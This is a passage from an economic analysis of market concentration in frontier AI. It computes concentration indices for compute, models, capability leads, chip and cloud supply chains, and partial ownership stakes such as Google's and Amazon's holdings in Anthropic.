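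If Anthropic had matched OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and the other fleets had stayed the same, the index would have risen by only 11 points, to 2,230. It would rise much more if both companies' fleets outgrew the other three. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had twice OpenAI's 2025 fleet and the others were unchanged, the index would be about 2,730.

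## Shares of frontier models and the size of the lead

Computing power is an input used to produce capable models. Comparing the models themselves would be more direct, but capability has no natural shares, because test scores don't add up to a total the way sales do. If one company sells $60 million of a product and another sells $40 million, customers have spent $100 million and the first company's share is 60%. If one model scores 60% on an exam and another scores 40%, a customer who uses both doesn't get 100%.

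Combining the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score still doesn't give the shares that an HHI needs. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a score of this kind. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Gaps between scores are meaningful, so a rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. Ratios between scores are not meaningful, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. An HHI for capability therefore needs a substitute for shares, and the easiest one is to count models.

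### Counting models

Akimitsu counts the frontier models that each organisation releases in a year. The 164 models released in 2025 give an index by developer of around 490, equivalent to about 20 developers releasing the same number of models each. The index by developer's country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026.

Part of the difference between the two indices is arithmetic. Grouping developers by country raises the index just as mergers would, so the index by country can never be lower than the index by developer. The country index is relevant to rivalry between the United States and China, but it is a poor measure of how many companies a customer can choose from.

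The rise in the index by country is also uncertain, because much of it depends on only 23 models released in 2026. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones released 68, which gives an index between 4,040 and 4,150, depending on how the other 17 models divide among countries. That is about 1,100 points higher than in 2023. The remaining rise of about 1,400 points comes from the 2026 models. If each of these belongs to one country, only a split of 16, 6 and 1 produces the 2026 index of 5,539. Moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index to 5,198. Treating the 23 models as a random sample of the year's releases gives a standard error of about 900 points, and Akimitsu calls the 2026 figure provisional.

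A bigger problem is that a count weights a breakthrough and a minor variant equally. For July 2026, for example, Epoch AI lists 12 new models with ECI scores, from 145 to 162. OpenAI released three of them, all versions of GPT-5.6, on the same day. Google and the start-up Thinking Machines released two each, and Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot and SpaceXAI one each. The table applies four counting rules to these models. "Near the best" means within 5 points of Claude Fable 5, the top public model at the time.

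| What is counted | Counts | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Every model | OpenAI 3, Google 2, Thinking Machines 2, five others 1 each | 1,528 |
| Every developer with a new model | Eight developers, 1 each | 1,250 |
| Every model near the best | OpenAI 2, Anthropic 1 | 5,556 |
| Every developer with a new model near the best | OpenAI 1, Anthropic 1 | 5,000 |

The index ranges from 1,250 to 5,556 for the same month's releases. A low index from a broad count, like Akimitsu's 490, shows that many organisations can produce a model good enough to make the list, though few may be able to match the best one.

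### Training compute

Weighting each model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, prevents a small variant from counting as much as a flagship. But developers often keep this number secret.

Missing figures make the index more uncertain here than in sales data, where the total for "others" is at least known. Suppose three developers have known and equal amounts of training compute, which gives an index of 3,333, and a fourth publishes nothing. By the formula for a missing firm, the true index is 2,500 if the fourth developer is the same size as the others and close to 10,000 if it is far larger, and the published figures cannot narrow that range.

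Outsiders estimate the missing figures, and their estimates can be badly wrong. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute of Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) discussed Kaplan's post in *backslashN's Shortform* and reported that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could still exceed 10²⁶ operations, because the claim covers only "most" models.

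Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. The company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that Willison (2025) posted in March.

If every developer's figure were wrong by the same factor, the error would cancel out in the shares. But Kaplan's correction covers only Anthropic, and an error in one developer's figure can raise or lower the index. If three hypothetical developers each used 10²⁶ operations, the index would be 3,333. Overestimating one of them threefold would change the shares to 60, 20 and 20% and raise the index to 4,400. If that developer had instead used half as much as each of the others, the true shares would be 20, 40 and 40%, and the index would be 3,600. Overestimating its use twofold would then make all three look equal and lower the index to 3,333.

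Restricting the index to very large models would be worse, because a cut-off at 10²⁶ operations would leave out most of a leading developer's 2026 models.

Even exact figures for training compute would measure what went into a model rather than how capable it is. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI's Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Its ECI score is 147, between Claude Opus 4's 143 and GPT-5's 150. Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in capability. If so, shares of training compute are a weak guide to who has the best models. They are probably a worse guide than shares of computing power, which at least show what a developer could try next.

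### Turning scores into shares

Converting capability scores directly into shares, without using the inputs, makes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google look almost equal. In early November 2026, Anthropic's best ECI score was 174 and OpenAI's was 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), while Google's was 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Dividing each score by the total of 509 produces an index of 3,335, almost exactly the minimum of 3,333 for three firms with equal shares.

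That result comes from the choice of scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the raw scores are stretched and shifted so that the two reference models score 130 and 150, which are just convenient numbers. Subtracting 165 from every score would leave the gaps between models unchanged, but the three developers would have scores of 9, 4 and 1 and shares of 64%, 29% and 7%, and the index would be 5,000.

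A better method uses only the gaps, so that the zero point no longer matters. Give the best model a weight of 1, and halve the weight for every d points that a model is behind:

weight = 2^(−gap/d)

Each developer's share is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. OpenAI is 5 points behind Anthropic and Google is 8 behind, so the only remaining choice is the scaling constant, d.

| d (points that halve the weight) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | HHI |
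|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9,342 |
| 2 | 80.7% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 6,740 |
| 5 | 54.6% | 27.3% | 18.0% | 4,058 |
| 20 | 38.5% | 32.4% | 29.2% | 3,378 |

By choosing d, an analyst can get any index between 3,333 and 10,000 from the same three scores. With eight developers the lower limit would be 1,250.

One argument for d = 5 is that it would make shares roughly proportional to the length of task a model can complete. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in that length. But task lengths can't be added either, since two models that can each handle a ten-hour task can't necessarily handle a twenty-hour task together.

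A more sensible choice would be the d that matches how strongly customers respond to a gap in capability. Economists use the same kind of formula to model how people choose between products. But estimating d this way requires data on what customers chose, and anyone with those data can calculate market shares directly.

Some scoring systems have a constant that ties score differences to the chance of winning. On the LMSYS leaderboard, users judge which of two models gave the better answer, and a model that leads another by Δ points has a 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) chance of beating it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) lists the top four developers on 4 November 2024 as OpenAI (1340), Google DeepMind (1303), xAI (1290) and Anthropic (1286). OpenAI's model had a 55.3% chance of beating Google's. Weighting each developer by 10^(score/400), which matches that formula, gives an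 index of 2,542, just above the minimum of 2,500 for four firms.

Yet Korinek and Vipra also report that OpenAI had a significant lead in users and revenue at the time. The two findings are compatible, because a customer who prefers one model's answers 55% of the time has no reason to send it only 55% of the work and may well use it for everything.

### How far ahead the leader is

It seems better to measure how far ahead the leader is instead of measuring shares. The lead is also closer to what matters in a race between developers. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, which was 5 points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

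The lead in months is the lead in points divided by the rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. At that rate, Anthropic's 5-point lead over OpenAI was 5/14 of a year, or 4.3 months, and its lead over Google was 6.9 months.

How long a lead lasts depends on the rate of improvement as well as the gap in points. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a 5-point lead would be ten months. The record has recently risen much faster than the long-run trend, from 162 in June 2026 to 174 in November, and at that rate the lead was about two months. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the score of Claude Fable 5.2 is just one data point.

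The figure of 4.3 months describes the lead when Claude Fable 5.2 came out, and the gap may have narrowed since. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 later in November, and Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a separate capability index, ranked it second.

Another way to measure a lead is by how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. Mantell and Stewart make this comparison for cybersecurity, using a specialised version of the ECI. The best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so open-weight models were six to seven months behind. The best closed models scored 171, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Dividing that gap by the general rate of progress, 14 points a year, gives a lead of more than nine months instead, because that rate doesn't fit cybersecurity. Comparing dates avoids this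 problem, but it works only if the follower has reached a level the leaders once held.

The scores are also uncertain, with a 90% interval about 6 points wide for most frontier models. These intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model is ahead, probably because many models share the same benchmarks and therefore the same errors. A 5-point lead is thus less doubtful than the intervals suggest. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored only 3 points lower, and a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score of 169.

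Scores also change when new results arrive, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them together. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, their scores were 169 and 166. The scores rose by 3 and 2 points, while the gap grew by only 1, so a lead should always be calculated from two scores published at the same time.

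Lee's main finding is that the leader depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A customer who buys AI mainly to write code would have disagreed with the overall ranking.

### How many developers are close

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 had a significant technological lead and OpenAI therefore had most of the sales. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard. One of them, xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

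That was a rapid change, but the 16 developers had passed a model that was 20 months old and had not caught up with OpenAI. The original GPT-4 scored 1186 and OpenAI's latest model scored 1340. By the LMSYS formula, the newer model would win about 71% of comparisons between the two. A count of developers near the frontier has to compare them with the best model at the time.

The next table does this with ECI scores. It shows how many developers, including the leader, have a best model to date within 5 or 10 points of the top score. The counts come from Epoch AI's list of scores, except in the last row, which uses the November figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google only.

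| Date | Best model | Next developer | Within 5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI), 126.2 | Anthropic, 5.1 behind | 1 | 3 |
| 4 November 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI), 136.6 | Anthropic, 2.4 behind | 3 | 6 |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), 155.1 | Google, 2.0 behind | 2 | 6 |
| End of July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 162.5 | OpenAI, 0.8 behind | 2 | 8 |
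| 11 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 174 | OpenAI, 5 behind | 2 | At least 3 |

The number of developers within 10 points grew from three to eight by July 2026, while the number within 5 points was never more than three on these dates. Many companies can now get fairly close to the frontier, but the number at the very front has hardly grown since 2024. An index that gave all eight equal shares would not reflect this difference.

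Any cut-off will narrowly exclude some developers. The 5-point limit excluded Anthropic, which was 5.1 points behind at the end of 2025, and the Chinese developer Moonshot, which was 5.15 behind in July 2026. Google was 3 points behind in October 2026 but fell outside the limit in November because Anthropic had released a better model. Reporting two distances, as in the table, makes such cases easier to spot.

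The counts may also make open-weight developers look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes some evidence that these developers optimise their models more aggressively for benchmarks.

### How often the leader changes

Anthropic was the first developer other than OpenAI to pass GPT-4 on the ECI, with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, more than eleven months after GPT-4's release. The lead has changed much more often since then. Counting that first change, Epoch AI's scores show 11 changes of leading developer by November 2026, so each lead lasted about four months on average. Some of these changes are too small to be sure of, such as the first, when Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points.

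Frequent changes don't mean that developers took equal turns. From GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 to 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the record, these were the periods in front:

| Developer | Times in the lead | Days in the lead | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 1,020 | 86.2% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 124 | 10.5% |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 3.3% |

Unlike scores, days in the lead add up to a total, so they have a valid HHI, which is about 7,550. Rivals overtook OpenAI four times in this period, and it regained the lead within three months each time. Korinek and Vipra noticed the same pattern on the LMSYS leaderboard, where OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after losing first place. Turnover is therefore incomplete evidence of competition without information on who keeps returning to the top. Since June 2026 the pattern has been less one-sided, with Anthropic, OpenAI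 and then Anthropic again holding the record.

A 2026 report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also found rapid turnover. According to the report, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, developers typically stay at the frontier for only a few months, and the number reaching it rose from two to eight in three years. The OECD defines the frontier as the best performance available at each price, so a developer can reach it with a mediocre model that is very cheap. The eight developers' models are therefore not necessarily close to the best, and it is a coincidence that their number matches the July count above.

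The OECD's version is probably more relevant to most customers, since few tasks require the most capable model regardless of price. It is less useful for judging which company could first build something that its rivals can't. The OECD treats the turnover as a sign of competitive pressure, but warns that control of chips, data and cloud services could still entrench a few companies.

### Models that the public can't use

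All these measures depend on released models, but developers have stronger ones they haven't released. Google, for instance, gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart.

A longer delay began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Anthropic didn't release a model of the same class to the public until June, when it released Claude Fable 5. OpenAI held the public ECI record for most of that time. On the cybersecurity version of the ECI, however, Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 162, so the company with the public record didn't have the strongest model, at least in that subject.

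Simple arithmetic shows how much delays can matter. If both companies improve at the same steady rate, then

internal lead = public lead + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Anthropic had a public lead of 4.3 months on 9 November. If Anthropic had held its model back for three months and OpenAI had held its model back for one, Anthropic's internal lead would be 6.3 months. If the delays were reversed, it would be 2.3 months. These delays are hypothetical, but the longer one exceeds the delay between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 by at most about a month. Faster progress makes the problem worse, because a three-month delay hides 3.5 points of capability at 14 points a year and 7 points at twice that rate.

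Delays in wider release also mean that the best available models differ from one customer to another. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents in industries such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. A bank with early access may have only one top model to choose from, while a small company without it can choose among several slightly weaker ones.

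Independent evaluators can only partly fill the gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of public models. Their organisation, METR, also had access to internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. The concern is reasonable for a company in a race, but it means that a leader has the strongest reason to withhold the information outsiders most need to measure its lead.

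Developers have begun to publish some internal measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The data on computing power could improve estimates of use shares, but none of the three measurements is a capability score for an unreleased model.

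OpenAI and Anthropic have also published curves of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. As Kaplan explains, this loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. Two companies' losses are comparable only if measured on the same text. Even then, models with equal losses could differ greatly in what they can do once training is finished.

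## Chip suppliers, cloud firms and shared investors

Developers that compete closely on capability often buy from the same few suppliers. Akimitsu used 2025 market figures to measure concentration in several of these supply layers. The effective numbers are calculated from his indices.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Effective number of firms | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 | Revenue, as a proxy for computing capacity |
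| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 | Market research |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 | Market research |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | Market research |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | near 10,000 | 1.0 | Only one maker exists |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make all of it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so the index for that market is at its maximum.

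The cloud index is the least direct of these because it uses revenue from all cloud infrastructure, much of which has little to do with AI. It is still fairly close to the index for ownership of AI chips, which is 1,231 to 1,324. The packaging index is 90 squared, or 8,100, because Akimitsu leaves out the remaining 10%. Including that share would raise the index to 8,200 at most.

Akimitsu cites an analyst estimate that one firm supplies about 86% of AI chips, but gives no index for them. An 86% share alone implies an index of at least 7,396. Nvidia accounts for about 65% of computing power sold in Epoch AI's chip counts, which implies an index of at least 4,225. The two shares may differ partly because Epoch AI counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which a survey of chip sales could miss.

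### Higher prices and lost supply

An HHI calculated for developers can make them look more independent than they are. Five developers with 20% of the market each would have an HHI of 2,000, and if one failed, customers would lose a fifth of supply. But even if each developer used a different company's chips, such as Nvidia's, Google's or Amazon's, all the chips would need advanced packaging, and 90% of that comes from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. If TSMC's packaging plants stopped, all five developers would have trouble getting new chips at the same time. Their existing chips would keep working, so the first effect would be to halt growth in their computing power.

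A dominant supplier can harm its customers by raising its price or by failing to deliver. Akimitsu separates the two with a standard result. When an input's price rises slightly, the percentage rise in the product's cost is the percentage rise in the input's price times the input's share of that cost. A 10% price rise therefore adds 0.01% to the cost of a chip if the input makes up 0.1% of that cost, and 5% if it makes up half.

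Gallium, a metal used in chips, is an example of the first kind. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. Because the metal is a negligible part of a chip's cost, even a large price rise would hardly matter to a chipmaker, but a complete loss of supply could stop production. This is a real risk, since China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

Akimitsu's abstract extends this conclusion to upstream inputs in general, which goes too far. His argument works for minerals, but he also cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for 60% of the full cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. A 10% rise in server prices would therefore raise the cost of the data centre by about 6%. Chip suppliers can hurt developers through prices as well as shortages.

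### Counting relationships between companies

Another way to study these dependencies is to map who deals with whom. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues searched for news and company announcements about 36 model developers and collected more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract the relationships in each document, such as investments, partnerships and sales. They checked 50 of these relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. One had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four could no longer be checked.

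They then calculated an HHI using each company's share of relationships instead of its share of sales. The result is 200 points for the whole network, 360 for models and 540 for chips and computing. These figures are much lower than Akimitsu's because every relationship counts equally, whether it is a sale of 100,000 chips or a small trial. A deal that the press mentions in three different months also counts three times, so the shares partly measure publicity. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by revenue would probably give higher concentration.

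They also conclude that concentration is rising, because the Gini coefficient, the share of relationships held by the top 10% of companies, and 1/HHI have all trended upwards. The first two do point to growing inequality. But 1/HHI is the effective number of firms, so its rise means the HHI has fallen and the network has become less concentrated by that measure.

The arrival of many small companies can produce this combination. In an invented network of ten companies, the leader has 30 relationships and the others have 10 each. Ninety start-ups then enter, and each signs one deal with an established company. The leader gets 18 of these deals and the other nine get 8 each.

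| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 100 |
| Leader's share of relationships | 25% | 16% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Share of the top 10% | 25% | 70% |
| HHI | 1,250 | 590 |
| Effective number of firms (1/HHI) | 8.0 | 16.9 |

The share of the top 10% jumps mainly because that group used to be one company and is now ten. The Gini coefficient rises because the start-ups are so much smaller than the established companies. Meanwhile, the leader's share has fallen. Cen and colleagues report that the number of companies in their network rose steadily, so something similar probably happened there. Their suggestion that activity is growing faster among the largest companies than among the fringe doesn't follow from these measures.

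The dataset is more useful for finding particular ties. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, and Google and Anthropic in 44. It also records that ASML led a funding round for the French developer Mistral in September 2025 and got about 11% of the company. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, on which Mistral and other developers ultimately depend.

### An index for partial ownership

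An ordinary HHI treats two firms as either fully separate or fully merged, so it doesn't count a stake of 11%. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) sets out a framework for analyzing partial stakes. The framework leads to a modified index, usually called the MHHI, which adds points to the HHI for ownership links between competitors.

The formula comes from the same Cournot model that connects the HHI to prices. Suppose firm 1 owns a fraction β of firm 2 but has no influence over it. When firm 1 pushes the price down by selling one more unit, it bears a fraction β of firm 2's loss as well as its own. Its margin rises from s₁/ε to

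(P − c₁)/P = (s₁ + β × s₂)/ε

Firm 2 owns nothing of firm 1, so its margin is still s₂/ε. Weighting each firm's margin by its share and adding them up gives

share-weighted average margin = (H + β × s₁ × s₂)/ε

The passive stake adds β × s₁ × s₂ to the index. If firm 1 also controls firm 2, it will run firm 2 for its own benefit. Firm 1 keeps all of its own profit but only a fraction β of firm 2's, so a dollar earned at firm 1 is worth 1/β times as much to it as a dollar earned at firm 2. Firm 2's margin becomes (s₂ + s₁/β)/ε, and the total increase in the index is (β + 1/β) × s₁ × s₂. With β = 1 this is 2 × s₁ × s₂, the usual increase for a merger.

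For firms with 30% and 20% of the market, the product of the shares is 600:

| What the larger firm has in the smaller one | Calculation | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| 14%, passive | 0.14 × 600 | 84 |
| 50%, passive | 0.5 × 600 | 300 |
| 100%, a full merger | 2 × 600 | 1,200 |
| 50%, with full control | (0.5 + 2) × 600 | 1,500 |
| 14%, with full control | (0.14 + 7.14) × 600 | 4,370 |

Controlling a partly owned competitor is worse for competition than buying all of it, because the owner gains by raising the competitor's prices and driving its customers to the business it owns outright. After a full merger, the owner would have no reason to favor one business over the other.

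The figure of 4,370 shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula holds market shares fixed. With a demand elasticity of 2, it implies that the smaller firm's margin is 117% of its price, which is impossible. In practice, the owner would shrink the smaller firm, perhaps to nothing. The calculation still supports the conclusion that control matters far more than the size of the stake.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

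Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that buy Claude, and it owns 13.4% of Anthropic. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that figure from the final prospectus for Anthropic's November stock market listing. An earlier version of the filing had projected 13.7% (*Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, EconoTimes, 2026). That projection assumed a price of $74 a share, and Google's $10 billion purchase bought fewer shares at the final price of $83.

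Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. The passive formula is therefore the right one, and the table applies it to market shares from earlier sections.

| Shares used | Google | Anthropic | Points from a 13.4% passive stake | Points from a full merger |
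|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, if Google earns $20 billion from Gemini | 16.0% | 52.0% | 111 | 1,664 |
| Computing power used by five developers, end of 2025 | 25.8% | 19.4% | 67 | 1,001 |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | 10.7% | 29.8% | 43 | 638 |

Revenue comes closest to meeting the model's assumptions. Measured by revenue, the index rises from 3,984 to about 4,095. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty about Gemini's revenue. If Google earns anywhere between $10 billion and $80 billion from Gemini, the stake adds between 66 and 204 points.

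The average also hides differences between the companies' incentives. With an elasticity of 2, Google's margin would rise from 8% to 11.5%, because some of the customers it lost would go to Anthropic, which it partly owns. Anthropic's margin would stay the same because it owns no part of Google.

Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic also depends on which shares are counted. Lichtenberg values Google's shares in Anthropic at $147 billion and the whole company at $1.5 trillion, which implies a stake of about 10%. The 13.4% figure probably leaves out shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those for employees' stock options. A 10% stake would add 83 points instead of 111.

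### Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is larger, at 14.6%, and also carries no votes. The stake would rise to 23.6% if Amazon converted all its remaining loan notes into shares, but a contractual cap that Amazon chose not to waive currently prevents this. Amazon's stake still adds less to the index than Google's, because Amazon's Nova models have a much smaller market share than Google's models. If Anthropic had 50% of the market and Amazon 2%, the stake would add 15 points now and 24 after full conversion.

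Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is similar. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion and said it owned roughly 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Later fundraising has probably reduced that percentage. If OpenAI had 30% of the market and Microsoft's own models had 2%, a passive 27% stake would add 16 points.

These numbers are low because the modified index measures ownership between competitors, whereas Amazon and Microsoft matter to developers mainly as suppliers and distributors. The same is true of Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic and sells chips to all three. Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, according to Fortune (2026). It also agreed to buy another $10 billion of stock in the listing, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, the second purchase is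 about 0.9% of the company.

The size of Nvidia's OpenAI investment is harder to establish. Cen and colleagues found 31 documents about it from February 2026 alone, with amounts ranging from about $20 billion to "up to $100 billion". Press reports of such deals often describe intentions, so it is better to wait for a company filing before including a stake in an index.

The index doesn't include loans between suppliers and developers. The chip company Broadcom is financing part of Anthropic's chip costs through $42 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The interest compounds instead of being due in cash, and at 9% a debt doubles in about eight years.

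### Cloud contracts

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report in January 2025 examined the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity, revenue-sharing rights and some rights of consultation or control, and that the developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff were concerned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it expensive to switch cloud companies, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers.

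Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, contains evidence on each concern:

- **Access:** Anthropic warns that cloud companies may put their own computing needs, or those of competing developers they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.
- **Switching:** Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.
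- **Information:** From January to September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces, compared with 11% in 2023. These arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, told the news site Axios in November that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

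Hirschman designed his index to measure this sort of dependence, but among trading partners rather than competitors. Anthropic's minimum payments average about $1.38 billion a month to Google and $0.92 billion to Amazon over the length of the contracts. It also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google's share of these payments is 39%, Amazon's is 26% and SpaceX's is 35%, which gives an index of about 3,420. Including any other suppliers would lower it. All three suppliers sell models that compete with Claude, but having three gives Anthropic some protection if one turns hostile.

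The fixed payments and the marketplace fees affect a cloud company's incentives differently. Google receives its $121.3 billion in fixed payments however well Claude sells, as long as Anthropic can pay, but it collects a marketplace fee only when a customer buys Claude through Google's cloud. The fee therefore works somewhat like a larger stake in Anthropic, giving Google another reason not to take those customers from Anthropic.

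Ownership links between a supplier and its customer can also lower prices. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and the only cost is $20 of computing power per unit. A single monopolist that owned both the data centres and the model would charge $60. If a cloud monopolist and a model monopolist each set their own margin, the cloud company charges the developer $60 and the developer charges customers $80. A cloud company that owned 13.4% of the developer would want the developer to sell more, so it would lower its charge to about $57, and the final price would fall to about $78.60. A stake of this size therefore removes only about $1.40 of the $20 that separate margins add to the price.

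### The dispute over shared ownership

When an outside investor owns parts of two competitors, neither of which owns the other, the effect depends on how much influence the investor has. *Lowering the Barriers to Entry to the Common Ownership Debate* (Truth on the Market, 2018) explains that an investor with shares in every airline on a route would prefer them not to start a price war. The airlines' managers may not act on that preference.

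The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu applied Salop and O'Brien's framework to US airlines in a 2015 working paper and found that fares tended to rise on routes where common ownership increased. NYSBA's *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019) discusses their paper. The US Justice Department investigated common ownership of airlines, and the FTC held a full-day hearing on the subject in 2018, according to Hemphill and Kahan.

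One of the framework's own creators became a prominent critic of this work. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, argues that the empirical studies are "not well tethered to economic theory" and that economists still don't know how ownership translates into control. The modified index is very sensitive to that question. For an outside investor, the framework gives the weight that firm i puts on firm j's profit as

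wᵢⱼ = (sum of γₖᵢ × βₖⱼ)/(sum of γₖᵢ × βₖᵢ)

Here βₖᵢ is investor k's financial stake in firm i, γₖᵢ is that investor's control over it, and the sums run over all investors. Each weight adds wᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ to the index.

If one investor owns 10% of each of the firms with 30% and 20% of the market, and control is proportional to ownership, the effect on the index depends on who owns the rest. If the other 90% of each firm belongs to a single owner, a different one for each firm, both weights are 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or 0.012, and the index rises by 15 points. If each firm instead has 900 separate small investors with 0.1% each, the weights are 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0009), or 0.92, and the index rises by about 1,100 points, nearly as much as in a merger. The second result assumes that small shareholders have almost no collective influence, which is doubtful, since managers who ignored the owners of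 90% of the shares might lose their jobs.

Another problem is that the modified index depends on market shares as well as ownership, so it can change even when ownership stays the same. If one firm holds a 14% passive stake in another and their market shares move from 30% and 20% to 25% each, the amount the stake adds to the index rises from 84 to 87.5 points. If the same event, such as a jump in demand for one airline, changes both market shares and fares, the index and fares will move together even if common ownership has no effect on fares.

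Critics accept part of the theory. An economist at the consultancy Compass Lexecon wrote in a 2017 note for the OECD that enough common ownership in a concentrated market can harm competition, because a merger is the extreme case of common ownership. But critics doubt that small stakes held by investment funds have had that effect.

This dispute matters more for Nvidia's and Microsoft's investments across several developers than for Google's stake. Nvidia's latest Anthropic shares have no votes, so under the formula they give Anthropic's managers no reason to compete less aggressively with OpenAI. Google doesn't need to influence Anthropic for its stake to affect competition, because it sets the price of Gemini and its managers know that some of the customers they lose will go to a company in which Google owns shares worth $147 billion.

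## Whether concentration gives AI developers market power

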